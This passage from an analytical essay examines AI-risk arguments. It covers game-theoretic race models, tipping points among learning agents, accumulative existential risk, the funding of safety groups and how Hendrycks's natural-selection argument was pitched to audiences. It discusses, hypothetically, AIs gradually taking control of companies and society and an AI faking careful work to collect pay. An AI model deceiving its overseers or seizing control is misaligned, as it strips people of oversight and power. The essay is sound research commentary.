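Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy *i*, fᵢ is the average payoff of that strategy, and f̄ is the average payoff across the population. A strategy's share grows while its payoff is above average and shrinks while it is below. This is the selection part of the Price equation when strategies are copied exactly. The lax agents in the earlier example had a fixed advantage over the strict ones, but in evolutionary game theory a strategy's advantage can change as it becomes more common.

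Suppose many AI developers compete in pairs. A safe developer earns 4 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one, which beats it to market. An unsafe developer earns 3 against a safe rival and 1 against another unsafe one. If *x* is the share of safe developers, they earn 4*x* on average and the unsafe ones earn 3*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 2*x*. The replicator equation becomes:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

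The last factor is positive only if *x* is more than one half. If 60% of developers are safe, they earn 2.4 against 2.2 for the others, and their share grows until everyone is safe. If 40% are safe, they earn 1.6 against 1.8, and their share falls to zero. Everyone earns 4 when all developers are safe and 1 when none are, so if too few are safe at the start, they end up with the outcome they all like less.

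A penalty of *p* on unsafe conduct lowers the share of developers who must already be safe for safety to spread from one half to (1 − *p*)/2. With a penalty of 0.5, a quarter is enough. With a penalty of 1, safety spreads from any share above zero, though slowly at first. Going from 1% safe to 50% takes about 51 of the equation's time units, compared with about 5 when starting from 10%. A penalty of 2 would shorten the rise from 1% to 50% to less than 4 units. If inspectors catch only half of the unsafe conduct, the fine must be twice as large to have the same effect. The regulator could drop the fine once more than half of developers were safe, because safety would then keep spreading without it.

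The mathematics' most useful addition to Hendrycks's argument is that the same competitive process can favour either safe or unsafe developers, depending on starting shares, payoffs and rules. Anyone who predicts that harmful traits will spread is making assumptions about all three, and a government can change at least the rules. We can't tell from the equation which of these conditions real developers face.

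### A published model of the race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a more detailed model in *To regulate or not*. Developers compete to dominate some field through AI, and a safe developer needs *W* rounds of work to do so. An unsafe developer skips the precautions, which saves a cost each round and makes it *s* times as fast. The developers share a small income each round, and the first to finish takes a much larger prize, which they split if they finish together.

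A developer that always skips the precautions has a probability *p*ᵣ of suffering a disaster that wipes out its winnings. It may also be caught in any round, and it then earns nothing for that round.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way, so we can ignore the income. We set the expected winnings per round to 1 for a safe developer with a safe rival. Two unsafe developers finish sooner, so each gets *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ) per round. An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize and gets 2*s*(1 − *p*ᵣ), while its rival gets about 0. The last three rows of this table use *s* = 1.5, the value Han and colleagues usually choose.

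| Race | Safe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented race | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented race, penalty of 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Published model, 20% disaster risk | 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Published model, 60% disaster risk | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Published model, 90% disaster risk | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

At a 20% risk, each developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rivals do, and all of them earn more if everyone is unsafe (1.2) than if everyone is safe (1). At 60%, each developer still does better by being unsafe, but if everyone is unsafe, each earns only 0.6, which is the same social dilemma that the two pharmacies faced. At 90%, a developer does better by being safe if its rival is safe, but not if its rival is unsafe, as in the invented race.

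Han and colleagues call these the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones. The innovation zone ends at *p*ᵣ = 1 − 1/*s*, or 33% here, and the compliance zone begins at 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. They recommend regulation that enforces safety only in the dilemma zone, because enforcement would change nothing in the compliance zone and would reduce developers' earnings in the innovation zone.

The starting shares of safe and unsafe developers matter less in their model than in the replicator equation. They simulate 100 developers who usually imitate more successful ones but occasionally choose a strategy at random. Given enough time, one of these random choices can spread by chance through the whole population, turning it from unsafe to safe or back again. The long-run result depends on which change happens more easily. In the invented race without a penalty, both are equally easy, so the population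 would spend about half its time in each state. This is an average over a very long period, so companies racing now will care more about the starting shares.

Starting out safe and then copying a rival's previous move often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it doesn't help in the model's short races, because an unsafe rival is already ahead by the time the other developer responds. Adding more developers to a short race also enlarges the dilemma zone, since a single unsafe one may be enough to win.

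In long races, where the prize is too distant to matter much, safe developers usually come to dominate. Han and colleagues think governments should sometimes *encourage* risk-taking in these races, because if disasters are unlikely, too much caution does more harm than good. Similarly, their later work found that punishing unsafe developers unconditionally can suppress beneficial innovation in some short races, according to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022).

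This advice is hard to apply to dangerous technology, because the model measures welfare as the developers' average payoff. At a 20% risk, they gain 0.2 each if everyone is unsafe. If each disaster harms outsiders by more than 1, the expected harm is more than 0.2, which outweighs the gain. In the basic model, a developer can lose only its winnings, so the model can't represent a catastrophe that kills everyone. The model is also general enough that in a later summary, *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), the racing teams can be companies or nations, though a country has more at stake than a firm if it loses.

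### Tipping points among learning agents

In these models, a strategy spreads when one developer copies another. The replicator equation can also describe how an AI agent learns from its own rewards, if we treat the shares of a population as the probabilities that the agent chooses each action. Wolfram Barfuss uses this link to study groups of learning agents. In *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (2023), he mentions that cooperation has also emerged among agents in much more complicated simulated environments.

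*Collective cooperative intelligence*, by Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2025. It proposed combining complexity science with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error at once. Its main concern is how people can cooperate to live sustainably, for example by protecting fisheries and the atmosphere. Its 14 authors include Jessica Flack of the Santa Fe Institute, a well-known centre for complexity research, and Tom Lenaerts, who co-wrote the race model. They also include Lewis Hammond, the lead author of the Cooperative AI Foundation's report, so the paper isn't independent evidence that complexity scientists had taken up the Foundation's ideas.

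The researchers illustrate their approach with two agents that share an environment. Each can gain by exploiting the other, but each time one does so, the chance that the environment collapses rises by 10 percentage points. After a collapse, both agents suffer at every step until the environment recovers, and the chance of recovery is only 1% per step.

What the agents learn depends on their discount factor, which measures how much weight they give to future rewards. Below 0.7 they always exploit each other, and above 0.85 they always cooperate. In between, the result depends on the strategies they start with, as it did in the invented race. When the experimenters slowly raised the discount factor, the agents switched to cooperation at about 0.83. When they lowered it again, the agents kept cooperating until it fell to 0.7.

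Complexity scientists call a sudden switch like this a tipping point. They call the difference between the way up and the way down hysteresis. Hysteresis is why a temporary penalty could have a permanent effect in the invented race. It also means undoing a harmful change may take much more effort than preventing it would have.

*Collective cooperative intelligence* also shows why a short test of a group of agents can be misleading. Two simulations with almost identical starting points appeared to settle after about 180 steps, barely changed for another 200, and then reached very different outcomes. A tester who stopped at step 300 would have missed the divergence. Learning slows down near a tipping point, however, and Barfuss and his colleagues hope that researchers can use the slowdown as an early warning. They think it highly likely that much larger systems have tipping points too. That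 is plausible, but an example with two agents is little evidence for it, and they leave open when such behaviour occurs.

### Learning that never settles

Georgios Piliouras studies cases in which learning agents never settle at all. In the simplest, many drivers choose between two roads each day, and each road gets slower as more of them use it. If xₙ is the share of drivers on the first road on day *n*, a common learning rule gives:

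xₙ₊₁ = xₙ / (xₙ + (1 − xₙ) e^(a(xₙ − b)))

The two roads are equally fast when a share *b* of drivers use the first one. The number *a* rises with the total traffic and with how strongly drivers react to delays. Suppose *b* is 40% and half the drivers start on the first road. If *a* is 2, the share falls to 45%, 43% and then 41%, approaching 40%. If *a* is 20, the share goes to 12%, 97%, almost zero and then 53%. Because all the drivers react to the same delay at the same time, they overshoot in heavy traffic.

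Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) proved in *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* that, in large enough populations, traffic is still chaotic when drivers adjust how quickly they learn. The drivers in their model take smaller steps when one road has clearly been better and larger steps when the roads have been about equally good. Such adjustments can stabilise small games, but in large ones there are still infinitely many starting points from which any two traffic patterns keep becoming arbitrarily similar and then diverging again. A tiny error in measuring today's traffic can therefore ruin a forecast, although long-run averages remain predictable for nearly all starting points.

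*The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) lists similar results for other games and learning rules. Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer, for example, found chaos in a wide range of two-player games with many possible strategies. If markets full of AI agents behave like this, nobody can confidently predict whether harmful behaviour will win out. But the 2023 proof covers only one learning rule and a choice between two roads, and commercial agents don't usually retrain themselves after every transaction.

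### Risks that accumulate

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) applied the idea of tipping points to whole societies. In the usual account of AI catastrophe, which she calls "decisive", an extremely capable system causes one abrupt disaster. In her "accumulative" alternative, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until an event it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

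She draws on systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance begins, spreads through a network, grows as one failure causes another, and pushes the whole system past a threshold. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democracy. Political trouble can then spread to the economy and the military.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Researchers usually class such problems as ethical or social risks of AI and treat existential risk separately. If Kasirzadeh is right, reducing fraud or surveillance now would also reduce existential risk.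 Her account ends with a collapse, whereas under gradual disempowerment people could lose their influence while society continued to run smoothly.

The argument depends on damage accumulating faster than people repair it. Suppose a country's banks and power grid can withstand a shock of size 100. AI-enabled attacks reduce this by 5 a year, and repairs restore 3. After 30 years, the country can withstand only 40, so a shock of 50 would make it collapse. If repairs restored 5 a year, the same attacks would cause no net weakening. Kasirzadeh estimates neither rate. She leaves the values of her thresholds to other work and says the time axis of her graph is purely illustrative. The argument also needs a reason why people could never rebuild, since countries have recovered from devastating wars. She describes how a catastrophe could happen and gives a good reason to monitor repairs as well as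 attacks, but she doesn't show that such a catastrophe is likely.

### How little data the models use

None of these researchers fitted their models to records of what AI developers do. Han and colleagues say they turned to theory because they couldn't easily get data on the race. The prize of 10,000 and the 50% gain in speed are illustrative numbers, and nobody can observe the probability of disaster because no such disaster has happened.

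The model's advice depends on how much faster developers move when they skip precautions. If skipping them makes a developer 50% faster, the innovation zone ends at a risk of 33%, and the advice for a race with a 20% risk is to leave developers alone. If it makes a developer only 10% faster, the zone ends at 9%, and the advice for the same race is to regulate them. A government would need to know how much precautions slow developers down before relying on the model.

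Researchers can measure some of the other quantities. Hammond and colleagues note that experiments have estimated the intensity of selection, meaning how readily individuals adopt the strategies of more successful ones, but the estimates usually apply only to the group and setting studied. Willis and colleagues applied the same kind of copying rule to strategies that language models had written, but they simulated the users. A proper test would need records of which agents companies try, keep and replace, and why, but companies have little incentive to publish those.

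More detailed simulations won't necessarily help. Barfuss and colleagues repeat a common criticism of models with many different agents, that they have too many adjustable parameters and rules that often lack empirical support. A modeller can make such a simulation produce almost any future. The simple models avoid this problem only by leaving out most of the differences between AI companies.

### Doubts about existential risk

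Some complexity scientists who take AI races seriously are wary of talk about superintelligence. Han and colleagues complained in 2019 that the public pictured AI as it appears in Hollywood films, which led to "unrealistic expectations and unnecessary fears". They also suspected that people were overselling claims about reaching human-level AI.

Han and colleagues' model suggests that claims that very powerful AI is near could do harm. At a disaster risk of 60%, unsafe developers dominate a short race, but safe ones take over in a long race. If developers act on how long they *expect* the race to last, persuading them that it will end soon could make them less careful, even if it will last decades. Warnings from groups that are trying to make AI safer could have this effect too. Han and colleagues didn't model this, but they said future models should include rhetoric about the race.

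Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute went further, arguing in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. She has also long doubted that a machine could be superintelligent and yet fail to understand what people want from it. That is a reasonable objection to the paperclip maximiser story, but it is much weaker against Han's race, where the developers understand the danger and take the risk anyway because they want to win.

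## Who paid for the work?

Universities and companies employed most of the academics who modelled AI races and learning agents, but the Center for AI Safety, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Prague group depended on donors. Most of the money in their public grant records came from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and people who made fortunes at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022.

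### The Center for AI Safety

The foundation Good Ventures is the largest funder of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* records a $5,160,000 grant to the Center in November 2022, its first year. The grant was for general support, which a group can spend on whatever it needs. Open Philanthropy gave another $4,025,729 in general support in April 2023.

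Open Philanthropy gave a further $1,433,000, mainly for a fellowship that paid philosophers to work on AI safety. The money also covered a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well AI systems withstand deliberate attempts to fool them) and prizes for safety competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference.

In October 2023 Open Philanthropy made the Center an "exit grant" of $1,866,559, enough for about a year of operating support. That brought its four grants to a total of about $12.5 million. Open Philanthropy announced no reason for leaving. Coefficient Giving has since appealed for new donors, partly to support organisations that Good Ventures "is not well-positioned to support", but that general appeal doesn't explain the decision about the Center. A funder might leave because it disagrees with a group, because its own plans change, or because it wants the group to find other donors. So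 neither the earlier grants nor the exit is evidence of whether Open Philanthropy accepted the selection argument.

The Center also received FTX money. During the 2023 fraud trial of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, the journalist Scott Nover reported that he had given the Center $6.5 million in 2022. The people running the bankrupt company were considering whether they could recover it.

This is hard to reconcile with the Center's accounts. The Center received $6,658,500 in grants and contributions in 2022, according to Cause IQ, which compiles data on American non-profits. That is almost exactly the FTX sum, so it can't also include the whole $5,160,000 that Open Philanthropy awarded that November. The Center may have recorded most of that award in 2023, or it may have left out FTX money that it thought it might have to return. If it did return the money, Bankman-Fried's gift paid for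 much less than the reported figure.

The Center survived after Open Philanthropy stopped funding it. Lucido Data's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists revenue of $10.2 million from the Center's 2024 tax filing. Tallinn's recommended support that year would cover only about a ninth of this, so other donors must have become important, though the filing summary doesn't identify them.

### Jaan Tallinn and the Prague group

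Tallinn donates on the advice of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which invites a few "recommenders" to estimate how much good each applicant would do with extra money. An algorithm combines their estimates, and Tallinn can adjust the result. The amounts below come from the fund's announcement for late 2023 and from its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the Center's sister organisation for political advocacy.

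| Round | Center for AI Safety | Its Action Fund | Prague group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $909,154 | $420,000 | $243,500 |
| 2024 | $1,146,000 | $1,621,000 | $64,000 |
| 2025 | $289,000 | $772,000 | $706,000 |

These figures are recommendations, and the fund warns that some may never become grants. It had already advanced $600,000 to the Action Fund in 2023 and $433,911 to the Center in 2025, in both cases more than it ended up recommending. Over the three rounds, the Action Fund got more money than the Center, so Tallinn was paying for lobbying at least as much as for research.

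Little is recorded about the Prague group's funding. The three recommendations total about $1 million. The Czech non-profit Epistea receives the money on the group's behalf. The 2025 sum includes a $306,000 matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. The group may have had other large donors whom these lists don't cover.

It is also unclear who paid for *Gradual Disempowerment*. The fund describes its recommendations for the group as general support and doesn't tie them to any paper. Some of the paper's six authors also had other employers, such as the University of Toronto in Duvenaud's case. Tallinn's recommenders gave the Prague group the least in 2024, just before the preprint came out in January 2025, and the most in the round that followed. The larger sum came too late to pay for the preprint, but it may have been a response to it.

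The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its recommenders into tracks, and the three on the "Freedom" track recommended $689,000 of that larger sum of $706,000. The six on the main track recommended only $17,000. One of the three was Zvi Mowshowitz, who has called gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if AIs are aligned. The fund doesn't publish individual recommendations, so we can't tell whether he was responsible. But its process deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes, so a large grant doesn't necessarily show that AI safety funders in general were enthusiastic.

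Other personal connections didn't obviously help. Deger Turan, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, was on the 2024 main track, which recommended nothing for the Prague group. Atoosa Kasirzadeh was on the 2025 "Fairness" track, which recommended nothing for the Prague group or the Center for AI Safety.

Tallinn also spent most of his money on other things. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $19 million, about 15% of it for the Center and its Action Fund and 0.3% for the Prague group. In 2025 it recommended $34 million, about 3% of it for the Center and its Action Fund and about 2% for the Prague group.

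### The fortune behind the Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation began with a single donor, a Swiss non-profit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which committed $15 million in May 2021. The donor became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to *Polaris Ventures* on the EA Forum. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures.

Most of the donor's wealth came from its co-founder, Ruairi Donnelly. He was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, a trading firm with close ties to FTX, and became FTX's chief of staff in 2019. That year FTX let early employees buy its digital token, FTT, for 5 cents, weeks before public trading began at $1. Donnelly asked to take $562,000 of his salary as about 11.2 million tokens and had FTX send them to his charity. This account comes from the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From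 Insider Token Prices*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. At the opening price the tokens were worth about $11 million, or 20 times what he had paid. The charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens while he still worked at FTX.

Donnelly's lawyer told the *Journal* that the tokens were his client's unpaid wages and had never been FTX's money. According to Mintz's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, published by the lawyer's firm, nobody has accused Donnelly of misconduct. On this account, the Foundation's money came from an employee's pay and a very profitable investment, whereas the Center for AI Safety received a gift from the man who ran the exchange.

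The donor's wealth also changed quickly. A page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists it as about $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million that September, mostly in assets that were hard to sell. Volunteers edit the page, so the figures are rough. If they are right, the $15 million was a third of the donor's wealth in late 2020 but only about 4% of it a few weeks after the announcement. By July 2022 it had fallen to around $200 million. After FTX's collapse, CryptoPotato reported that Polaris had about $150 million, of which $30 million was stuck on the exchange.

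The donor has become more specific about its aims. In 2021 it spoke only of improving "the quality of life of future generations". The EA Forum now lists three aims for Macroscopic: reducing existential risks from conflict, for example through cooperative AI; preventing catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people; and improving the welfare of AIs themselves. Its own description on Idealist adds animal welfare. The first aim is close to that of the Center on Long-Term Risk, another Macroscopic grantee, which had set out to prevent conflict between powerful AIs. A donor worried about such conflict has good reason to fund research on cooperation, even if it doesn't share the optimism of the field's early papers.

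In 2021 the Cooperative AI Foundation named five "prospective" trustees: Allan Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Donnelly himself. Dafoe, Horvitz and Hadfield are still on the board. Amodei and Donnelly are no longer listed as trustees, but Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, now is. The donor therefore had someone on both lists, though trustees from outside it have always been in the majority.

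Macroscopic also invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, so it gains if Anthropic prospers and might lose if research on multi-agent risk led to expensive regulation. This is a conflict of interest, although the grant records contain no sign that it affected what the Foundation funded.

### Public agencies and the 2026 call

The 2025 report drew on the Foundation's own money and on public grants from the British agency ARIA and the American National Science Foundation. Research agencies usually fund a scientist's project without approving each paper that comes out of it, so a grant to one of the report's 44 authors is weak evidence that an agency had decided multi-agent risk was important.

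In June 2026, ARIA joined a programme to fund research on the risks from large numbers of interacting agents that belong to different owners. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers up to $10 million for this research. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation that funds unconventional research. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is also supporting the programme.

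Researchers could apply for up to $300,000 or up to $1 million. At those limits, the whole fund would pay for about 33 of the smaller projects or ten of the larger ones. Applications closed on 9 August, and the partners expected to announce the winners in autumn 2026. They want proposals in four areas:

- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- the science of how networks of agents fail, or gain abilities that their members lack
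- the systems that agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments
- ways to monitor large populations of agents and limit the harm they do

These areas match several of the report's risk factors, including network effects, emergent agency, and commitment and trust. None is devoted to selection, though a study of which agents spread through a virtual marketplace might qualify under the first or second area. The partners expect market forces to solve some of the problems and want to pay for work on the rest. They view competition more favourably than Hendrycks, who thinks market forces are a large part of the danger.

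The call broadens the group of donors, but by less than the list of partners suggests. Google DeepMind already had close ties to the Cooperative AI Foundation, since two of the Foundation's trustees and several of its advisers work there. ARIA had already funded work that contributed to the 2025 report. Schmidt Sciences is the only partner that doesn't appear in the earlier records described here. The Foundation did not announce how much each partner would contribute, so money from outside the existing group could make up most of the $10 million or only a small part of it.

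### What the money bought

Much of the money paid for people's time. According to Lucido Data's summary of its 2024 filing, the Center for AI Safety paid its executive director about $321,000, its policy lead $213,000 and a research engineer $192,000. Lewis Hammond, the lead author of the 2025 report, is research director at the Cooperative AI Foundation, so Macroscopic's commitment presumably paid for much of the work on the report, though most of the other authors had jobs elsewhere.

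The Cooperative AI Foundation also spends its money on research grants, doctoral fellowships, workshops, prizes and online seminars. It has focused particularly on people early in their careers, through partnerships with two training programmes, MATS and PIBBSS. Tallinn also supports both programmes. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $289,000 for MATS and just over $1 million for PIBBSS, with nearly all of the PIBBSS money as a matching pledge. Macroscopic, under its earlier name, also committed $3 million to a laboratory for cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the EA Forum. Vincent Conitzer, who leads the laboratory, is one of the Foundation's advisers.

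A young researcher could therefore train in a programme that Tallinn supports, win a fellowship from the Foundation and join a laboratory that Macroscopic helped establish. Each step would look like a separate endorsement on her CV, although two donors would have paid for all three.

Donors in a small circle can still be right, and somebody has to fund a subject before it is popular. The larger problem is that grant records don't show what would have happened without them. Suppose a donor gives a university $100,000 for a doctoral student who studies collusion among trading agents. If she would otherwise have worked on image recognition, the grant has added several years of research on collusion. If the university would have hired her to study collusion anyway, the grant has added none, though the university can now spend $100,000 on something else.

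The Foundation tries to deal with this by prioritizing improvements that would be unlikely without its support. But it has to guess in advance which those are, and nobody can check afterwards what would have happened without the grants. General support is even harder to assess, because no record connects the money to a particular paper. Open Philanthropy gave the Center $5,160,000 four months before Hendrycks released his selection paper, and he might well have written it without the grant.

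Versions of the multi-agent, structural and selection arguments were all in print by 2019, before the Foundation had its $15 million and before the Center for AI Safety existed, so money can't explain where the ideas came from.

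## How did the groups fit their arguments to different audiences?

The three groups tried to persuade different audiences. The Center for AI Safety addressed the public, students and philosophers. The Cooperative AI Foundation addressed researchers and officials. The Prague group began with readers of AI safety forums and then turned to machine-learning researchers. The groups gave each audience different examples and remedies, and sometimes made a different claim, so people who agreed with one version might not have accepted the others.

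### One sentence and one essay

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and public figures from more than two dozen countries signed it, according to the Center's newsletter a week later. The statement doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so it was open to people who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus and to people who thought Hendrycks was wrong about natural selection. This probably helped the Center collect signatures, but it also means the signatures aren't evidence for the selection argument.

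The next day, Hendrycks (2023) gave TIME magazine's readers his own explanation in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*. He began with the statement, admitted that experts still debate what form the risks will take, and asked readers to imagine an AI assistant that starts by drafting a chief executive's emails and ends up running the company.

The story Hendrycks told in TIME is the darker of the two in his paper, with one boss in place of many companies. In the paper, he called it fictional, speculative and "far from certain". In TIME, he just asked readers to imagine it, and the magazine put a picture of its cover, "The End of Humanity", in the middle of the essay.

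In TIME, Hendrycks reduced the Lewontin conditions to a single sentence. To show how quickly AIs might evolve, he compared them with fruit flies, which can change measurably in fewer than ten generations. He left out kinship, reciprocity and the Price equation, which is reasonable in a magazine. He also left out the objection that people might breed AIs as they breed dogs, although he had answered it in the paper's appendix. This omission is more serious because readers would not have learned that the argument had an obvious weak point.

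The remedies also became simpler. Hendrycks dropped the moral parliament and the AI Leviathan and asked for regulation and government money for safety research, which voters can ask politicians for. He pointed out that corporate investment in AI had grown from $12.7 billion in 2015 to $93.5 billion in 2021, while companies had little commercial reason to pay for safety.

Hendrycks hedged his central claim in both the paper and TIME, writing that natural selection "may" have more influence over the future than people do, but he was more certain about the consequences in TIME. In the paper's story, it "may be challenging" to take power back from AIs that control important parts of the world, whereas in TIME he wrote that once we hand over control, "we won't get it back". He offered no new evidence that the loss would be permanent.

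The strongest wording is in the newsletter, where the Center for AI Safety, which told readers they needed no technical background, called Darwin's laws an "unavoidable" problem for AI development. Hendrycks had accepted in his paper that global coordination could avoid the problem.

In the same passage, the Center called the need to race towards dangerous AI "imaginary". It borrowed an analogy from another TIME essay, by Katja Grace, in which a crowd on a frozen lake sees gold on the far shore. Anyone who sprints for the gold may fall through the ice, so even a selfish person should walk. If this is right, AI companies have less reason to race than they think, and some of the competition behind the selection argument rests on a mistake. Selection could still occur without a race, but the Center didn't explain how its selection argument fits with its claim that the need to race is imaginary.

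In response to the newsletter's evolutionary framing, a reader on the EA Forum asked whether changing what the market rewards might be less fragile than aligning each AI separately. The reader suggested heavily taxing AIs that do a job by themselves, but not AIs that help a person do it. This policy wouldn't depend on anyone building a perfectly unselfish AI. Another forum user agreed with the reader and added that American companies typically pay less tax when they automate a job.

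### An economist asks for a model

An economics blogger had already responded much less favorably to Hendrycks. The Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (April 2023) asks why he drew such extreme conclusions from a series of verbal arguments when biology and economics both have many formal models. The blogger wanted a model with two specific features.

One objection was that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first. This is close to the domestication objection that Boudry and Friederich later developed. The blogger doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, and wondered whether we should worry mainly about AIs that trade in financial markets.

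The other was that people can give AIs contracts that reward good work. Suppose a careful job brings in $100, a careless one brings in $40, and the extra care costs the AI the equivalent of $20. The owner charges the AI a fixed $70 and lets it keep whatever the job brings in. A careful AI comes out $10 ahead and a careless one loses $30, so the AI takes care even when nobody is watching. Economists know that such a contract can work perfectly if the worker is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average earnings.

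But this works only if the AI wants the money and can't cheat. If it could fake a careful job and still collect $100, it would keep $30, and the contract would reward deception. Hendrycks worries about this kind of AI. A contract between an owner and an AI also does nothing for anyone else the AI harms. Even so, Marginal Revolution was right that Hendrycks would have had to say when customers' preferences protect people and when they don't if he had used a model.

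The blogger also criticised Hendrycks for publicly putting the probability of doom above 80%, and asked how well tested a model should be before the director of a safety organisation announces such a figure. The post ends with a joking offer to talk him down to 79%. The joke is fair, since verbal arguments can't distinguish 80% from 79%, or even from 50%.

The technology press was more excited. Analytics India Magazine's *The Darwinian Tale of AI Ruling The World* opens with machines ruling the world and reports that the paper had created "quite a buzz on the internet". In the interview, Hendrycks relied less on Darwin. He said that AI companies seemed to be in a prisoner's dilemma, where what is good for each company is bad for the public. He also complained that safety researchers had usually studied one agent at a time, although people were now releasing many. Readers can accept both the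 structural argument and the multi-agent one without believing anything about selfish AIs.

### Students and philosophers

Hendrycks, the Center's director, wrote a textbook for students, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. It included chapters on complex systems and collective action, so students could encounter the structural arguments in an ordinary course. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, recommended the book even to people who disagree with some of it. That is close to what "respectable" means here, although publishers select favorable endorsements. David Krueger, who also endorsed the book, later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so his praise is weaker evidence that the book had won over outsiders.

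The Center for AI Safety asked philosophers for help, telling them that the field's concepts were still "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined" and that they were the right people to clarify them. One sample question on the page for its *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* is what processes might shape the behaviour of advanced AI. Hendrycks had answered that question in his paper, but the fellowship left it open.

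The Center counted eighteen papers by the fellows, on topics such as interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI), corrigibility (whether an AI lets people correct it or shut it down) and worlds with several powerful AIs. No draft or article in the fellowship's news list has evolution or natural selection in its title, so the fellowship did more to bring philosophers into AI safety than to spread the selection argument. Fellows also sought feedback by posting their drafts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety researchers, according to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*.

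Some of the fellowship's philosophers later questioned the Center's emphasis on catastrophe. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), by two of them, argues that researchers should judge all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. The Center had made a similar appeal in its newsletter to people who work on AI ethics, hoping to build a coalition with them.

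The fellowship also led to the special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, which the Center for AI Safety lists among the things its fellows created. The June 2023 call for papers named two editors, Hendrycks and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University who was one of the fellows.

This issue included Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks. Kirk-Giannini, who posts on the EA Forum as cdkg, announced the reply there in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* and wrote that, in his opinion, it shows the evolutionary idea "has serious problems". The Center had supported Kirk-Giannini, and its director, Hendrycks, had signed up to edit the issue. It is to the Center's credit that Kirk-Giannini publicly sided with Hendrycks's critics. But the Center's involvement also makes the issue weak evidence that philosophers had become interested in the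 selection argument without its help.

Kirk-Giannini described Hendrycks's argument as a reason to think that value alignment is "bound to fail". Hendrycks was less fatalistic, and spent about thirteen pages of his paper on remedies. Boudry and Friederich were fairer to him. They praised him for defining natural selection rigorously, unlike many who had predicted the rise of the machines since the novelist Samuel Butler did so in 1863. Many of those writers had assumed that evolution drives life towards greater perfection, which would make machines the obvious next step.

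Boudry thinks the framing misleads people about what will happen under human control, but he doesn't want them to stop using it. In Quillette in 2026, he called Hendrycks's paper "seminal" and complained that evolution gets surprisingly little attention in debates about AI catastrophe.

Readers could easily confuse this debate with a separate one about evolution among safety researchers. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) disputed the argument that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead because human abilities once did. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but that learning is lost when they die. Pope therefore thinks the human leap had causes peculiar to evolution, so it provides little evidence about how AIs improve in training. This doesn't refute Hendrycks, who claims that choosing which AIs to copy is a kind of selection, not that training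 resembles human history. But anyone who had just read Pope might be suspicious of a paper called *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.

### A report with its readers among the authors

The Cooperative AI Foundation involved its intended readers before finishing its report. According to Hammond and colleagues, the work followed preliminary discussions in 2023 with members of the British government's AI taskforce, now the AI Security Institute. That year the Foundation also ran a hackathon on multi-agent safety with Apart Research, a group that organises short research events. Some of the report's case studies came from the hackathon.

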